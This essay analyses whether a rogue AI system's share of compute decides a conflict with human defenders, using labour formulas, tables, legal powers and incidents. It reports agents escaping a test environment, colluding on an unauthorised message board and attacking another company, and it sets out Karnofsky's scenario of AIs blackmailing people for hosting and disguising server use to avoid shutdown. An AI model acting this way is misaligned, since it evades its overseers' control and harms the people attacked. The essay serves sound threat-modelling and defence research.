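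Smaller developers' results suggest that a shortage of compute slows progress but doesn't stop it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still produced the GLM models that trail the frontier by about half a year in cyber tests. But Zhipu also had a research staff and could buy chips and data openly, so a rogue system with the same number of chips might progress much more slowly.

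## What a share of compute means in a conflict

The owners of the world's AI chips use almost all of them for work such as training models, serving customers, running experiments and ranking social-media posts. A rogue system could instead use nearly all its chips to fight. Its share of the world's compute can therefore greatly understate its share of the AI labour in the conflict, at least until other owners redirect their chips.

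### Effective share

The labour that one side brings to a conflict is the product of three quantities:

labour = C × a × w

C is the number of H100e the side can run, a is the fraction of them at work on the conflict, and w is the number of human-equivalent workers per H100e on the jobs that side has to do. With D for the defenders and R for the rogue system,

ratio = (C_D ÷ C_R) × (a_D ÷ a_R) × (w_D ÷ w_R)

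The rogue system's effective share is its fraction of all the AI labour at work in the conflict, or 1 ÷ (1 + ratio).

Suppose a rogue system has 0.1% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and everyone else is on the other side. The other side then has 999 times as many chips. If both sides run equally good models equally well, w cancels out, and the ratio of workers depends on how many chips each side uses. The table assumes that the rogue system uses all 20,000 of its H100e, enough for about 290,000 workers at Epoch AI's central rate.

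| Defenders' chips at work on the conflict | H100e | Workers | Ratio | Rogue system's effective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 million | 290 million | 999 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 2 million | 29 million | 100 to 1 | 1% |
| 1% | 200,000 | 2.9 million | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 290,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The percentages in the first column are illustrative. The 999 depends on which denominator is used, and it counts every other chip owner as a defender, including companies that would not take part. The five large American developers alone had about 306 times as many H100e as the rogue system in the example.

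The rogue system probably could not use all its chips for the conflict either. It would have to pay $1.4 million a day in rent. If it earned that by selling work at $6 per hour of human labour replaced, the price in *Compute as People*, about a tenth of its workforce would be occupied with earning the rent, and the 10-to-1 ratio would become 11 to 1. A system running on hijacked chips would pay no rent but might have to leave many of them doing their normal work to avoid notice.

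The two sides can also differ in w, even with the same model, because their jobs differ. If finding a weakness takes ten times as many tokens per hour of human work as repairing one, the searching side gets a tenth as many workers from each chip. If the work gets harder by the same factor for both sides, both workforces shrink but their ratio stays the same.

A lead in workers also helps less on a single problem than on many separate ones. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.7, a side with 999 times as many workers produces only about 126 times as much.

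### Better software or faster copies

The next table starts from the 10-to-1 case, with 1% of the defenders' chips at work, and changes one thing at a time. The speeds start at 13 tokens per second. They and the throughput lost at each speed come from the May 2026 tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Change | Ratio of defenders' labour to the rogue system's |
|---|---|
| None | 10 to 1 |
| Rogue system's software is 3 times as efficient | 3.3 to 1 |
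| Rogue system's software is 10 times as efficient | 1 to 1 |
| Defenders' software is 3 times as efficient | 30 to 1 |
| Rogue system doubles its copies' speed to 26 tokens per second | 16 to 1 |
| Rogue system raises its copies' speed to 37 tokens per second | 58 to 1 |
| Defenders double their copies' speed to 26 tokens per second | 6 to 1 |

A threefold advantage is about one year of ordinary progress in models and software. The defenders are more likely to have it, because they can keep training better models.

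Running copies faster makes a side look worse in this table because the ratio measures work per day, not how soon any one job finishes.

In Erdil's simple model, GPT-4 runs fastest on 173 H100s. A rogue system with 20,000 well-connected H100s could therefore run about 115 instances at top speed, each as fast as any instance the defenders could run on the same type of chip. With their 999-fold lead, the defenders could run many more copies at that speed. Their copies would be faster only if they had better hardware or a better model, or if the rogue system had to use older, scattered machines that could not reach the same speed.

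### How much of a developer's compute is labour

Even a company trying to automate its own research may use only a small share of its chips to run AI workers. In Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, the leading company has about 15 million H100e in late 2027, or 15% of the world's stock. It runs its AI researchers on 6% of them, about 900,000 H100e.

A rogue system with 0.1% of the world's compute at that date would have 100,000 H100e. The company would have 150 times as many chips, but only nine times as many would be running AI researchers. Those researchers would be working on better models, so they would contribute nothing to the conflict until the company reassigned them.

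Dean's budget for monitoring is closer to a standing defence. It takes 4% of the company's compute in late 2027, which is six times as many chips as the rogue system has. Most of that would go to monitoring the company's own models, so it might not help against a system running elsewhere. The 4% is also hard to reproduce. Dean's rule is that a model that uses a tenth as much compute checks half the text that the company's models read and write for customers and research, which gives only about 1% for late 2027.

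Dean calls his section on how the company uses its compute a best guess. He keeps the share low, at 6%, to leave room for experiments. A company under attack would have less reason to reserve compute for experiments, so it could use more than 6% for defence.

### Switching chips to defence

The defenders can answer that parity at 0.1% holds only until they respond. The rogue system is already using all its compute, while they can increase the amount they use a thousandfold. OpenAI alone had about 900,000 H100e in research and training at the end of 2025. If it moved all of them to defence, it would have 45 times as much compute as the rogue system and could still serve all its customers.

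If the defenders can put a fraction a of their chips to work, and nothing else differs, the rogue system needs this share of the world's compute to match them:

share needed for parity = a ÷ (1 + a)

At 1% it needs about 1% of the world's compute, at 10% it needs 9%, and at 50% it needs a third. On labour alone this is a strong reply, if the defenders can make the switch in time.

The technical part can be quick. A server receiving Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights at one gigabyte per second would have them in a little over eight minutes. Many of the chips would already be running models. In Dean's budget for late 2027, 45% of the company's compute serves customers, runs AI researchers, monitors models or writes synthetic training data, and those jobs all use finished models. Chips in a training run can switch to running models too, and the developer can resume the training later if it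 has saved the run's state.

Noticing the problem can take much longer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's own agents broke out of their test environment. The agents had regained unintended internet access by 8 July, but the security alert that started OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July. One of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how serious those signs were.

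If the defenders took eleven days to reassign any chips, the rogue system in the example would have done 3.2 million days of human-equivalent work by then. The defenders could then do the same amount in about two and a half hours with 10% of their chips, but this would not undo a theft or an intrusion that had already happened.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped the evaluation runs, locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest reinforcement-learning runs. It also committed much more compute to monitoring its models' reasoning, though it did not say how much. The episode shows that a developer will interrupt training after a serious incident, but not how many chips it could use for defence within a day.

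Defenders also need a model that will accept the task. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that responders first sent records of the attack to leading commercial models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. For that task, w was zero on those models, however many chips ran them. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that open models let it work "without asking anyone's permission".

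Hugging Face had enough chips but lacked a usable model until it switched to the open model GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. The company says agents running the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours a reconstruction that would usually take days. The job may have needed very little hardware. If each event took 2,000 tokens, an invented figure, the records would total 34 million tokens. Eight H100s could process that in about two and a half hours at the throughput behind Epoch AI's central rate.

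Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, and any stolen passwords in it, away from outside companies. The same concern limits how much a developer's spare chips can help anyone else. Millions of AI workers in OpenAI's data centres cannot repair a hospital's network until the hospital lets them in, and many organisations would hesitate to give that access during an attack. The defenders' share of compute should therefore include only chips running AI copies that can reach the systems that need defending.

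How much the defenders lose by switching chips to defence depends mostly on the work that stops. At $3 an hour for each H100e, 1% of their chips would rent for $14 million a day and 10% for $144 million. Owners or tenants are already paying for most of that capacity, so the additional loss comes from delayed training or lost customers. A developer could probably tolerate delaying a training run by a few days. A long defence would be harder to sustain, especially if rivals kept training and serving customers.

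### Who may order the switch

A developer can reassign the chips it uses, whether it owns or rents them, as long as its contracts allow the new work. A cloud company has less freedom with chips it has rented to others. If neither acts voluntarily, a government might try to compel them. In the United States, the most likely tool is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

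*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers under the Act. One lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', and federal agencies regularly use it, including for software and IT services. The other lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which could cover data centres. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are largely untested.

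A priority order would put the government at the front of the queue for a model that a developer already sells. Taking chips from a training run would probably require the allocation power. An order for a version of the model without its usual restrictions would raise a further dispute. Rozenshtein explains that the government could call this the same product on different terms, while the developer could call it a new product that the Act does not clearly oblige it to make. Because refusal carries criminal penalties, a developer that objected would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. Courts can sometimes do that within days, but loading a model takes less time.

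As of February 2026, the Act's most recent extension ran through September. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that President Trump invoked part of the Act on 22 October to support the oil industry, so the Act presumably remains in force. An American order could reach the owners of most AI chips, since five American companies hold over 70% of the world's AI compute. It would have much less force over chips owned by foreign companies.

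A government can also use its legal power to take chips away from a company. In February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, the Trump administration apparently dropped a threat to use the Defense Production Act and chose instead to declare the company a supply-chain risk, according to Lawfare, a publication on national-security law. In a Lawfare discussion, Rozenshtein pointed out that two of Anthropic's main cloud providers, Amazon and Google, are defence contractors. On the broadest reading, the order would have barred them from doing business with Anthropic and cut off its compute.

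Anthropic used 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 60 times as many as the rogue system in the example. Lawfare argued that the order went beyond what the law allows. Still, a government that can interrupt that much computing by declaring a company off limits has power that the effective-share formula does not measure.

### Copies that act against their owner

The formula so far assumes that every chip works for whoever owns or rents it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the alternative, which it calls a rogue deployment, where a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission and may use its developer's own chips. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated used an unauthorised message board,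 and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

When the copies on a chip change sides, the ratio changes twice over, because the defenders lose that labour and the rogue system gains it. Suppose the defenders have 200,000 H100e at work and the rogue system has 20,000. If 10% of the defenders' copies work for the rogue system, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 4.5:1, and if 45% do, the two sides are equal.

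A developer's other agents could add more computing power. If OpenAI had used 6% of its compute at the end of 2025 to run AI researchers, as Dean expects of the leading company in 2027, those researchers would have had about 105,000 H100e. If a fifth of them had acted together against the company, they would have had as much computing power as the rogue system in the example, without stealing weights or renting chips.

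This also weakens the defenders' reply about switching chips. If the rogue system is a copy of the developer's best model, the copies that the developer assigns to defence may share whatever made the first one act against people. Switching more chips to that model could then help the rogue system. Defenders could use a different model, or have one check the copies' work, but they would lose some ability if that model is weaker.

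An owner has one advantage over a rogue system on its own machines, because it can turn them off. This helps only if the owner knows which machines to turn off and the system's copies have not spread. METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

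METR acknowledges that each company could leave the exercise without public notice and remove confidential details about itself, so the report may make the industry look safer than it was.

### Whether numbers decide

Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes essay that what matters is the total number and resources of the AI systems compared with those of people. He compares the AI systems to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He suggests that nobody would dismiss these humans just for being far away and having no bodies here.

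By that standard, 290,000 workers is a small number. It equals about 0.006% of the world's working-age population, whereas Karnofsky's 300 million copies would equal 6%. His argument applies to a rogue system with 0.1% of compute only if the system can grow or gain allies, and he expects both. If the rogue system in the example sold all its work at $6 an hour, the income would pay for roughly ten times as many chips as it already had. He also thinks AI systems with different owners might cooperate against people, so he rejects the idea that competing companies and governments would keep one another's systems in check.

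Karnofsky devotes an appendix to the objection that people could switch off the servers. He accepts that, if the threat became obvious, people could destroy most of the AI population by attacking or shutting down a few sites. The AI systems would therefore need somewhere safe to run. He suggests that they could persuade or blackmail people into renting property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing normal work. A fairly small protected site could hold a very large population. So even if numbers decide a conflict, they matter only after the AI systems have secured access to hardware that nobody will turn off.

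The danger Karnofsky describes may not require hundreds of millions of copies, and an organisation may not be able to use that many. An organisation that gained a million workers overnight would have to give them jobs, managers and a way to avoid duplicating one another's work. Products would still have to pass through factories, trials and regulators. Many of the copies might contribute little in their first year, when their numbers would matter most to Karnofsky's argument.

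A much smaller group could still be dangerous if it had good access or a powerful protector. Two governments racing for an AI advantage might each knowingly give their systems a secure site and control of weapons. Those systems would then be hard to remove even if they were outnumbered and did not hide. Computing power is no obstacle to a small group, since 700 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 37 tokens per second would need only about 250 H100e, or 0.001% of the world's stock.

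If access matters that much, then passwords, legal authority and control of buildings and power supplies may count for more than labour on either side. Hugging Face ended the intrusion by closing the weaknesses, rebuilding the affected machines and cancelling the stolen credentials. Those credentials would not have worked for an attacker with ten times as many copies either. METR's distinction between starting a rogue deployment and making it robust also fits this view, since whether a deployment survives an attempt to remove it depends on more than the number of agents.

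But labour and access are hard to separate, because each can produce the other. A large workforce can search for weaknesses, impersonate people and look for someone willing to rent it a server. Hugging Face's responders used AI labour to work out which credentials the attackers had touched, so that they could be sure of cancelling the right ones. Legal authority, too, helps only when officials know which machines to seize and can reach them.

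Controlled exercises could show how much the number of agents and their access each matter. Researchers could build an isolated copy of a company's network and set 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents to attack it with the same starting access. They could then keep the number fixed and vary the access, from no password to an administrator's account. If success kept rising with the number of agents, that would support Karnofsky. If it levelled off after a few hundred, large numbers would matter less. If one administrator's password raised success more than a hundredfold increase in agents did, access would be a better predictor of success than numbers.

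The same exercise could test the defence by varying how many copies it had, how soon it received an alert and whether it could cut off the attackers' machines without asking permission. Developers could also run timed drills on their real hardware to find out how long it takes to move a tenth of their chips from training to defence, and who has to approve it. Records of incidents would help if they included how many agents each side used and what stopped the attack. METR tentatively plans another assessment of the developers in late 2026. If METR finds that agents can keep running after their developer tries to shut them down, turning off the servers will be a weaker answer to Karnofsky than it was in early 2026.
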